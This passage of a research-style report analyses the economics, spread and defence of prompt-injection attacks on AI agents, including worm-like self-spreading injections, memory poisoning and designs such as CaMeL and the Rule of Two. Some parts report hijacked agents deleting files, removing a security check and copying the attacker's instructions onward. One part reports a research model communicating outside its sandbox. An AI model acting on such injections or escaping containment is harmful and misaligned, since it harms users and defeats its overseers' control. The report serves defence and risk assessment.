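Successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition seem to have been concentrated in fewer scenarios than independent attempts would produce. Dziemian and colleagues counted about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, of which 0.5% succeeded. If participants had spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and every attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have hijacked the model in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. Participants chose their own scenarios, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

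Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. The agent may flag a strange message, the user may see it, or the provider may spot a series of similar failures. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working and a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, who then has to stop, the attacker succeeds before being exposed only about a third of the time, however many attempts they are prepared to make. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has published a real figure.

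An attacker can reduce this risk by practising on their own subscription to the same product, paying a fixed cost instead of making many risky attempts. The provider may still notice the practice, and a message that works in rehearsal can fail because the victim's agent will have different settings and memories.

### Why many possible attacks never pay

Most internet users come to no obvious harm in a given year, although many ignore security advice. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why. Somebody who attacks millions of people has to profit on average, and a trick that works on one person may lose money when repeated on everyone, so attackers don't always go for each person's weakest point. Their example is a bank password based on the name of the customer's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would get an attacker into some accounts,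 but it would cost far more than those accounts are worth.

Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal has to choose targets, gain access and turn the access into money, and that security research has concentrated too much on gaining access. Choosing targets is hard when good ones are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it.

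Getting the money out is often harder still. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a way that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not the supply of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

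Control of a victim's computer was also worth little. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand hacked machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. If the criminal in the invented message campaign earned 18 cents per success instead of $40, they would need the message to work on 11% of agents to break even.

Those prices are about 15 years old, and cryptocurrency has since made it easier to take irreversible payments, but the general pattern still seems to hold. Muncaster (2026), in *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One*, reports Google figures showing that disclosures of new software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Known exploited flaws also increased, but only from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Muncaster also cites research claiming that attackers have exploited just 1% of the flaws found by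 AI. Some exploitation goes undetected, and attackers may use some of the newer flaws later, but for now the number of possible attacks is growing much faster than the number attackers are known to have used.

None of this protects people from attackers who don't want money. Herley notes that someone who only wants a politician's files or a celebrity's photographs has nothing left to do once they gain access.

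### What an agent does for the attacker

A hijacked agent can do some of the work that used to make attacks unprofitable. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Ordinary spam is scalable, but carefully personalized phishing isn't, because somebody has to research each recipient. An agent with access to the victim's mailbox already has the information an attacker would otherwise have to look for. It could probably find the name of the victim's dog in an email from the vet, and the victim would pay for the search.

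In EchoLeak, the attacker could rely on Copilot to pick out the most sensitive material, so the same message could have gone to a junior clerk and a finance director without any research on either.

This could matter most for people of ordinary means. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that attacks requiring effort for each victim make sense only against people worth far more than average, so most users never experience them. If an agent does that work for the attacker, most users become less protected. No observed campaign has yet shown this.

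An agent that can buy things may also remove the problem of turning access into money, because it can pay the attacker directly. The fake documentation sites that Zscaler found tried this with a $3 licence. At that price, an operator with the same $2,000 of costs as the invented campaign would need 667 payments to break even, which means reaching 1.3 million agents at a 0.05% success rate. A higher price would reduce the number of payments needed, but whoever checks the card statement would be more likely to notice it.

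Criminals who already send phishing emails have much lower extra costs when they target agents, because they have already paid for the addresses and the sending. In the fake chief executive campaign that Microsoft described, one additional payment of nearly $50,000 would be far more than the cost of writing a few lines for agents.

The extra lines can make an email easier to detect. If they cause filters to stop another 5% of the messages, the criminal loses about 5% of the income from attacks on people. As long as those attacks work well and few inboxes have agents, leaving the lines out may be more profitable.

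### Bounties and contest prizes

Prices paid for attacks on agents would help check these calculations, but few are public. In March 2026, OpenAI began offering rewards for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) gives no amounts, but it requires that the attack work at least 50% of the time.

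That threshold excludes many attacks that could be profitable. The invented campaign needs a success rate of only 0.05%, a thousandth of what OpenAI requires. The rule is understandable, because a company can't easily investigate a report it can't reproduce. But under the published rule, OpenAI wouldn't pay a researcher for an injection that works one time in ten, even though it would be valuable to a criminal.

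Prizes at the Pwn2Own contests provide actual dollar amounts. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contests, included coding agents in Berlin in May 2026 and in Ireland that October. The table combines the schedules in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* and *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (both Zero Day Initiative, 2026) with the Berlin results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). The WhatsApp prize is from the previous year's Irish contest, as reported in *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750* (Paganini).

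| Target | Contest | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Printers | Ireland 2026 | $20,000 on offer |
| Claude Code | Berlin 2026 | $40,000 on offer |
| OpenAI Codex | Ireland 2026 | $40,000 on offer |
| Samsung Galaxy S26, remote | Ireland 2026 | $50,000 on offer |
| Microsoft SharePoint | Berlin 2026 | $100,000 paid |
| VMware ESXi, which runs virtual computers | Berlin 2026 | $200,000 paid |
| Google Pixel 10, remote | Ireland 2026 | $300,000 on offer |
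| WhatsApp, zero-click | Ireland 2025 | $1 million on offer |

The organizer therefore offers twice as much for an attack on a coding agent as for one on a printer, but only a small fraction of what it offers for one on the most expensive phone. In Ireland, the Japanese team Ikotas Labs broke Codex on the first day with a single flaw, and at the very end won $300,000 for chaining several flaws together on the Pixel 10 (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). Difficulty can't fully explain the prices, though, because a remote attack on the Galaxy was worth only $10,000 more than one on Codex.

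These prizes also mostly reward conventional software flaws. The flaw that Ikotas Labs used against Codex in October was an argument injection, a programming mistake that lets an outsider slip extra options into a command. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), contestants had to attack the agent through something like a web page or a code repository. Manipulating the model's output counted only if the attack crossed a security boundary, so an injection that only made the agent give its user bad advice would have won nothing. Flaws that required the user to have turned off permission requests didn't count either. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the successful attacks on coding agents to developer tools with too much power and to misplaced trust between agents and users.

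The closest thing to a price for an attack like EchoLeak is a $50,000 bonus in the Berlin rules. It was available only to contestants who exploited an Office application, such as Word or Excel, and also got Copilot to leak data or carry out an action.

Attacks on coding agents don't seem to be scarce. On the last day of Pwn2Own Berlin, two teams broke into Claude Code with flaws that somebody had already found, and received $20,000 each. A broker would be wary of paying much for a flaw that others keep finding. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, also describes an "overwhelming" number of registrations for Berlin, which led the organizer to cap the Irish contest at 80 entries and mostly admit researchers with a record of past rewards. Those registrations were for all kinds of targets, so they are only weak evidence about agents.

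Gray Swan's competition gives an even lower figure of $4.63 per successful attack ($40,000 in prizes for 8,648 successes), but this isn't a market price. Gray Swan fixed the prize pool in advance, so twice as many successes would have halved the figure even if the attacks were no easier. Many participants presumably also took part for practice, reputation or fun. A buyer should expect to pay more than $5 for an injection that works against a finished product with its filters on.

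### Why brokers may not be buying

No exploit broker appears to have published an offer for a prompt injection or any other attack on an AI agent. This may be simply because the latest public offer from any broker came a year before Dots and Muse.

An injection would also be hard for a broker to sell. Brokers' customers pay for attacks that stay secret and work when needed, but injections leave readable evidence and are less predictable than phone exploits. A customer who has paid millions also wouldn't want an attack that could stop working the next time one company changes its filters.

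Brokers may be buying privately, or their customers may not need them, because a government that can hire a few good researchers can develop its own injections. The criminal market does have a public price, about $150 a month for the tools that Proofpoint found. A year's subscription costs about $1,800, close to the invented campaign's entire budget.

### States, criminals and sellers

Intelligence services can satisfy the formula most easily, because they want information and don't have to turn it into money. The best-funded ones probably gain little from attacking agents, because they can already buy phone exploits that are more reliable and give far more access. Services with smaller budgets, and their contractors, could gain much more. If three months of work on an office assistant cost a hypothetical $50,000, one to five inboxes at i-Soon's prices of $10,000 to $75,000 each would cover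 it.

Criminals gain most where they already have a way to get paid. Invoice fraud is the clearest case, because the victim's accounts department sends the money and one success can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. Stealing data from ordinary people's agents looks much less attractive, because the thief would still have to sell the data or use it to get into a bank account, and would face the difficulties Herley described.

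Ordinary sellers who want to influence what agents buy probably gain the most compared with what they could do before. A shop that puts instructions for agents on its own product page doesn't have to find victims, because the agents come to it. Each visit costs the shop almost nothing, and the shop makes its money through a normal sale. The buyer receives a real product, may be happy with it, and has no obvious reason to ask for a refund.

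The attack can therefore be profitable even when the amounts are small. Suppose the shop spends $100 on the text, 20,000 agents read the page in a year, and each extra sale brings in $10. The shop recovers its $100 if the text changes the decision of one agent in 2,000. The criminal needed the same 0.05% success rate, but with five times as many targets and four times the value per success. Real customers may be much harder to steer than the simulated users that Wang and colleagues tested, but the shop would need only a tiny part of the effect they found.

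The instructions already on the web are consistent with this. Khodayari and colleagues found far more that promoted something than that sought confidential information, although thieves have more reason to hide theirs. A thief who tries the method risks prison. A seller risks less, such as its place on a marketplace or its customers' trust, and can try the method openly on its own site and stop if anyone complains.

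## Could one message affect many agents at once?

A criminal who emails 100,000 agents and hijacks 50 of them has harmed perhaps 50 people. The same message could do far more damage if the agents all run the same model and fail together, if each hijacked agent writes to other agents, or if agents save the attacker's instructions in memory and keep following them after the message is gone.

### Many agents with one weakness

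OpenAI launched Dots on a single model, GPT-6 Astra. When many agents run the same model, a malicious message that works on one has a good chance of working on the others.

When agents share a model, one message can hijack many of them at once, even if the average number hijacked per message doesn't rise. Suppose an attacker sends each message to 1,000 agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of obeying it. If the agents fail independently, each message hijacks about ten of them. If they all have the same weakness and one message in a hundred exploits it, that message hijacks all 1,000 and the other 99 hijack none, which is still an average of ten per message.

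Real agents fall in between, because their settings, memories and mail differ and a model may respond differently each time it reads the same message. Using a variety of models gives limited protection, since many attacks that beat the most robust model in Gray Swan's competition also worked on others. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) similarly used the same poisoned content to plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

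That study also tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. Detectors trained on one model and adjusted for another scored 0.74 to 0.85 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors built for the second model scored only slightly better, at 0.77 to 0.88. Attacks therefore seem to leave partly similar traces in different models.

If many agents share a weakness, one message sent to all of them can affect them all, even if no agent passes it on. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler imagines an attacker who spends months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI system might read a message. The attacker sends nothing until most people have connected an agent.

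### When a hijacked agent writes to others

A worm is an attack that copies itself from one system to the next. Whether it grows depends on the reproduction number, a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics. For agents, it is the average number of others that each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

*reproduction number = agents reached by each compromised agent × share that read the message × share that obey and pass it on*

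The attack shrinks with each round and dies out if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, and it grows if that average is above one. In this invented example, 100 agents are compromised at the start, every agent reads the message, and 1% obey it and pass it on.

| | 20 contacts each | 200 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 0.2 | 2 |
| New cases in round 1 | 20 | 200 |
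| New cases in round 2 | 4 | 400 |
| New cases in round 3 | About 1 | 800 |
| New cases in round 10 | 0 | 102,400 |
| Total after 10 rounds | About 125 | 204,700 |

The message is equally persuasive in both columns, and only the number of contacts differs. A contact counts only if they have an agent that reads the message. If one in ten of the 200 contacts had such an agent, the reproduction number would fall back to 0.2. An attack that dies out today could therefore spread later simply because more people have connected agents to their mailboxes, which is much of what worries Miessler.

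Fast growth would end sooner than the right-hand column suggests, because people who write to each other tend to share contacts, so later messages increasingly reach agents that are already compromised. An attack that dies out, as in the left-hand column, can still be large if it starts large. If the original mailing compromised 100,000 agents, a reproduction number of 0.2 would add about 25,000 more.

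A sending limit lowers the first factor. Cutting the limit from 200 messages a day to 20 would lower the reproduction number from 2 to 0.2, provided that somebody stops the compromised agent within a day. Otherwise the agent will reach all 200 contacts in ten days, so the limit mainly delays the spread.

Approval lowers the last factor, and even a mediocre human check can help. If users approved the sending as often as Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, the reproduction number would fall only from 2 to 1.7. At the approval rates of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, it would be 1.1 with the short description and 0.5 with the statement of consequences. These figures are only illustrative, because the studies tested other kinds of request. In this example, the attack would die out if users stopped just over half of the messages, though that would still be a poor result for the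 people whose agents sent the rest.

### Self-spreading injections in the laboratory

Cohen and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). Their worm, Morris II, is named after a 1988 internet worm. In laboratory tests on email assistants, it extracted private data and compromised a new assistant with one in every five emails the model wrote. At that rate, a compromised assistant would need to write to only about five others for the attack to sustain itself. They also built a filter that stops the worm by checking whether a model's output is suspiciously similar to its input, and reported high accuracy with few false alarms.

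Other early work looked at agents that cooperate within one system. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a review, describes how Lee and Tiwari got malicious instructions to spread through the ordinary messages between agents. Chu warns that one compromised agent could take over a company's whole network of agents this way, because the agents trust each other's messages. Chu lists this among "production incidents" but describes only what could happen.

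TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to services such as email. Radware showed that an attack could persist in ChatGPT and spread like a worm. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025.

In March 2026, *AgentWorm* studied OpenClaw, an agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. Its attack survived a restart of the agent and spread to other agents. In May, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reported that attacks can spread between different agent platforms, so using a variety of products may not contain an attack. It also found that letting an agent read can be more dangerous than letting it write, contrary to what traditional security models assume. This matters for agents such as Dots, whose background tools are read-only.

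OpenAI's own finding came from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents in simulated email, file and Slack tasks carried out a harmful instruction and copied it into their output, where another agent could read it. In one case the agent deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security check from a software project. OpenAI discovered this on 27 June 2026 and published it on 25 September.

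The email and file tests used research versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack test used GPT-5.5, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would behave. OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the instructions, not a chain of agents infecting each other. This establishes that the last factor in the formula is above zero for those models but doesn't provide a reproduction number. OpenAI is now training its models to resist this kind of copying. Cross also recommends that a person approve any bulk sending.

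### Poisoned memory

Deleting a hostile message doesn't end the attack if the agent has already saved something from it. *Hidden in Memory* demonstrated this on commercial assistants, which stored false memories about their user and could act on them in later sessions. In its tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. When an agent later retrieved the memory, it did what the attacker wanted 60% to 89% of the time. The overall risk also depends on how often the agent retrieves the memory. If it did so half the time, for example, the model that almost always stored the memory would carry out the attack in about 30% to 44% of cases.

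*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) examined personal assistants that save material from their tools as part of normal work, the setting closest to an agent that reviews a mailbox unprompted. It found few defences designed for this setting and no earlier work that had tested this attack route against state-of-the-art agents. The second claim seems a little strong, since *Hidden in Memory* had tested leading commercial assistants with outside content two months earlier.

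*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that general defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, presumably because many of them inspect content when it arrives, while a stored memory looks like the agent's own notes. Progress has also been hard to measure. Chu surveyed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that take effect across sessions. *MemoryDojo*, published in November 2026, now offers one. It takes an agent through a series of tasks, plants hostile content in one, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's aim in a later one.

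A poisoned private memory normally affects one user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that many agents may read the same entry in a shared store. If one agent summarizes a hostile email in notes that all of a team's agents consult, that single email could mislead them all.

Memory can also undo the benefit of a sending limit. In the earlier example, an agent that forgets the instructions at the end of the day reaches 20 contacts, while one that remembers them for ten days reaches 200.

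### How much damage could one message do?

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that two conventional worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of either could have cost around $100 billion. An attack on agents would match NotPetya if it hijacked 10 million of them and caused an average loss of $1,000 per agent.

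Their report is about worms that people build with AI's help, so the comparison with hijacked agents is imperfect. The main obstacle they identify is finding an exploit that spreads without user interaction and takes extensive control of widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya had one only because somebody leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. A self-spreading injection doesn't need this kind of exploit, so far more people could attempt it. But it can do only what each hijacked agent is allowed to do, which for most personal agents is much less than controlling the computer.

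Not everyone who releases a worm needs a profit, so attacks on agents could still happen even if they are unprofitable for most criminals. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would do so again if AI made it easy enough.

Permissions may help keep the harm contained. An agent that can't send messages can't email the attack to anyone, and Muse has to ask its user before sending an email. Products also differ in their filters and their channels for sending data out, so an attack like EchoLeak would need reworking for each one. But the cross-platform experiments show that these differences don't always stop an attack.

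The strongest protection is probably the provider's ability to fix all its agents centrally. After its own testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser agent a retrained model and stronger safeguards. A provider could also stop an attack that was already spreading by blocking all its agents from sending messages while it worked on a fix.

It is less clear that providers would do this within hours or days. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, although it had less reason to hurry because it knew of no attacks. *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a faster response inside OpenAI, where monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had found a way to communicate outside its sandbox, and the run ended in less than three hours. But that was a single run on OpenAI's own systems, and cutting off a service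 that millions of customers pay for is a harder decision.

Whether stopping an attack within days is fast enough depends on how often agents read and send messages. With 100 agents compromised at the start and a reproduction number of 2, an attack that completes one round a day would reach a total of 700 agents after two days. At one round an hour, it would pass 10 million in about 16 hours if there were enough agents to infect and their contacts didn't overlap. Even stopping a worm within hours can be too late to prevent serious damage. WannaCry cost about $1 billion, although an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours.

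AI providers also cannot control some systems. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a laboratory worm that runs a freely downloadable model on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut it off. The worm is malware that uses AI to choose its next steps, rather than a message that hijacks other people's agents, but agents that people run themselves on such models would be similarly hard to fix centrally. Repairing an agent's model may also leave false memories in place, wherever the agent runs.

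A disaster on NotPetya's scale therefore seems unlikely from personal agents that ask before they send. Coding agents are more worrying, because they can delete files and change software, and many users have turned off permission requests. In a smaller attack, an attacker could use one message to steal data from thousands of mailboxes before the provider reacts. The agents would only need to share a weakness and have a way to send data out, and wouldn't have to infect each other.

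### Has it happened?

According to 杨, no self-spreading injection was known to have attacked agents in ordinary use as of late September 2026. OpenAI had seen no effects outside its simulations and said it was publishing because the type of attack was new, not because of an incident. Radware's finding concerned a deployed product but was a demonstration by researchers.

The September account may be out of date, because Anthropic published a report in October that identified "AI worms" as a new threat (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Worms*). The term can also mean malware that uses AI to spread, and a confirmed case of that would not show that agents had infected one another through the messages they read.

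## Which designs reduce the risk, and by how much?

To defend against hostile email, designers can limit what the agent reads automatically, for example to email from known senders, or train the model to ignore instructions in email. They can also restrict which actions the agent may take, or close the channels through which data could leave. Only these last two measures still limit the harm after an attacker has fooled the model.

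### Filters and training

An injection filter is usually a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It checks each email or web page before it reaches the agent's main model. If the filter finds suspicious text, it removes that text or blocks the whole item. Filters take little compute and work without a person present.

A strict filter can make an agent almost useless, because agents need to follow some of the instructions they come across, such as a checkout page telling visitors to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way. With either of two well-known filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, the agent completed almost none of the tasks.

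Developers can train the main model itself on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows an instruction planted in an email, until it favours the answers that follow the user. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama, is a well-known example.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. The attackers beat all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

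Training has improved since then. *SecPO* (2026) describes a new training method and tests it with three kinds of adaptive attack. The most successful worked 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. Other kinds of attack might succeed more often. Training probably also explains part of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

### CaMeL on one email task

An attacker who takes over an agent can use it to do anything it could do for its user. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from organizations including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich recommend designs that keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

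CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of this type. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model called the planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder.
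2. Another model reads the email and returns an address. This reader can't use any tools, and the planner never sees the text of the email.
3. The software that runs the program records that the address came from an email, which an outsider may have written.
4. Before sending anything, the software applies a rule that allows email only to recipients the user trusts. If the address isn't on the list, it can ask the user.

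If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but the program has no forwarding step and the reader can't add one. The attacker might instead get the reader to return a false address for Bob. CaMeL's rule stops this because the software tracks where the address came from. Willison proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but without the tracking, and that design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. Neither of CaMeL's protections requires a model to recognize the attack.

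The protection is strong in tests, but agents complete far fewer tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents in simulated workplaces. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the rules off. On AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, another team found that CaMeL completed 7 of 21. Other published results for this family of designs show smaller losses, of up to 30%, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how strict the rules are.

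Garby and colleagues also measured how much of the protection comes from planning before reading. They paired each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that would never be in the plan, such as a money transfer when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the attacker could misuse a step already in the plan, so only the rules could help. Planning first can also fail if the request is too open-ended. One task was to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and with the rules off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained.

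The rules block some legitimate tasks because they don't distinguish unusual requests from dangerous ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user, so it blocks this payment because the details are in the email. The same rule can also be too lenient. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the rule checks that the money goes to Joe but doesn't check the amount, so a false price on a web page could make the user overpay.

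Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules, and users can tire of its approval requests and start granting them without checking.

### Recovering the lost usefulness

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. Garby and colleagues did this by allowing exceptions. The planner in their agent, RANDORI, can mark a particular piece of outside data as acceptable to act on before any model has read it. RANDORI completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

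Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Recording where data came from cannot help here, because the user did ask the agent to obey the file. CaMeL's developers had already encountered this case and excluded it from what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

RANDORI also comes with computer-checked proofs that its tracking works. CaMeL has no such proofs, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking through which a program could leak a secret. But RANDORI's proofs don't stop a planner from making too many exceptions.

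Another way is to tell the planner what the rules are. Microsoft's FIDES works much like CaMeL, but its planner doesn't know which actions the rules will block, so it sometimes reads an email it didn't need and loses permission to act. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor, Prudentia, that plans around the rules. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any human approval, and how many approvals it needed in total for the tasks it completed. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

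| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with data tracking and rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

This is the most relevant comparison for an agent that works overnight. Earlier studies compared restricted agents that got no human help with unrestricted agents, so restrictions seemed only to reduce what agents could do. Compared with an agent that has to wait for approval, a restricted agent can do more than twice as much on its own. Prudentia still left about 40% of the tasks unfinished or waiting for a person.

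Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question rather than ten. That should reduce fatigue, but a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything in it. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop the harmful actions they were asked about, which is optimistic given how often people approve dangerous requests.

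More precise rules also help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES rules, which restrict the agent once it has read anything untrusted, with rules that check the source of the data behind each action. The agent completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under the FIDES rules and 62.5% under the more precise ones, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. For most users that would be a very good trade. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and a determined attacker would look for attacks that the more precise rules allow.

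### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo also favours designs that plan first, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require this, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all of them either insecure or far too restrictive. CaMeL's completion rate fell sharply, because a fixed plan can't include a step that the agent discovers it needs only after starting the task.

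Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem with nearly every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote alternative steps in advance for what the screen might show. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL in AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add steps to these plans, but a misleading page could make the agent take the wrong branch, for example one that leads to a malicious website.

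*Twin Agent* (2026) replaces the fixed plan with two agents. One explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to the other, which has permission to act. This design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. Designers can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by changing how much the hints may contain. Unlike CaMeL, it offers no guarantee, because even a short hint may mislead the acting agent.

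Restrictions can also fail when designers move them to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea and another permission system, Progent, to agents that use a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, although a trained model, Meta SecAlign, did. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with results. These findings apply to the adaptations, not to the full CaMeL, but they suggest that restrictions work best on tools with a narrow purpose that a rule can refer to, such as sending an email, rather than on a command line, which can do almost anything.

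When a company uses several agents, protecting each one separately may not protect the group, because injections can cross from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections of this kind.

### The Rule of Two and the unattended inbox

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler guideline that designers can apply without building anything like CaMeL. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

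- It processes content that outsiders may have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the rule's last property is broader than his matching condition, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes purchases.

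An agent that reviews a whole inbox overnight already has the first two properties, so the rule forbids it to send email freely while its user is asleep. A strict reading would also forbid deleting a message or accepting an invitation, since both change something. Meta's own example is more lenient and focuses on sending, letting the agent write to trusted recipients at any time and to anyone else once a person has checked the draft. The agent could then read everything and draft replies overnight, but most replies to strangers would have to wait until morning.

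The designer could instead let the agent send freely but read only email from trusted senders. This would suit someone who mainly emails colleagues, but would be useless to a shop that gets orders from new customers. It also fails if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account.

Meta gives no success rate for the rule, and its effect depends on whether the designer has classified the agent correctly. Before EchoLeak, a designer might have thought that Copilot had only two of the properties because it couldn't send email. Meta also acknowledges that users may confirm requests without reading them, and that the rule suits background agents badly because asking a person is "disruptive or ineffective". It hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to check requests instead, but the protection would then depend again on models that an attacker might fool.

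### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is the clearest example of this approach in a finished product, because it closes channels through which data could leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it makes no live requests that could carry data to an attacker. It also can't show images in ordinary answers, which blocks the kind of channel that EchoLeak used in Copilot. These limits are fixed and don't depend on the model spotting an attack.

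Anyone who wants an agent gives up a lot by using Lockdown Mode, which turns off ChatGPT's agent mode and Deep Research. On personal accounts, it also blocks connected apps from taking actions that conflict with its protections. OpenAI says most people don't need it and recommends it for users such as executives and security teams.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that, even with the setting on, a hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and data might still leak through apps that an organization has left on. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026), who has criticized most other defences, thought the setting looked "really good". OpenAI has not given a figure for how many attacks it stops, so it is harder than with CaMeL to weigh its benefit against its drawbacks.

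### Could any design stop every injection?

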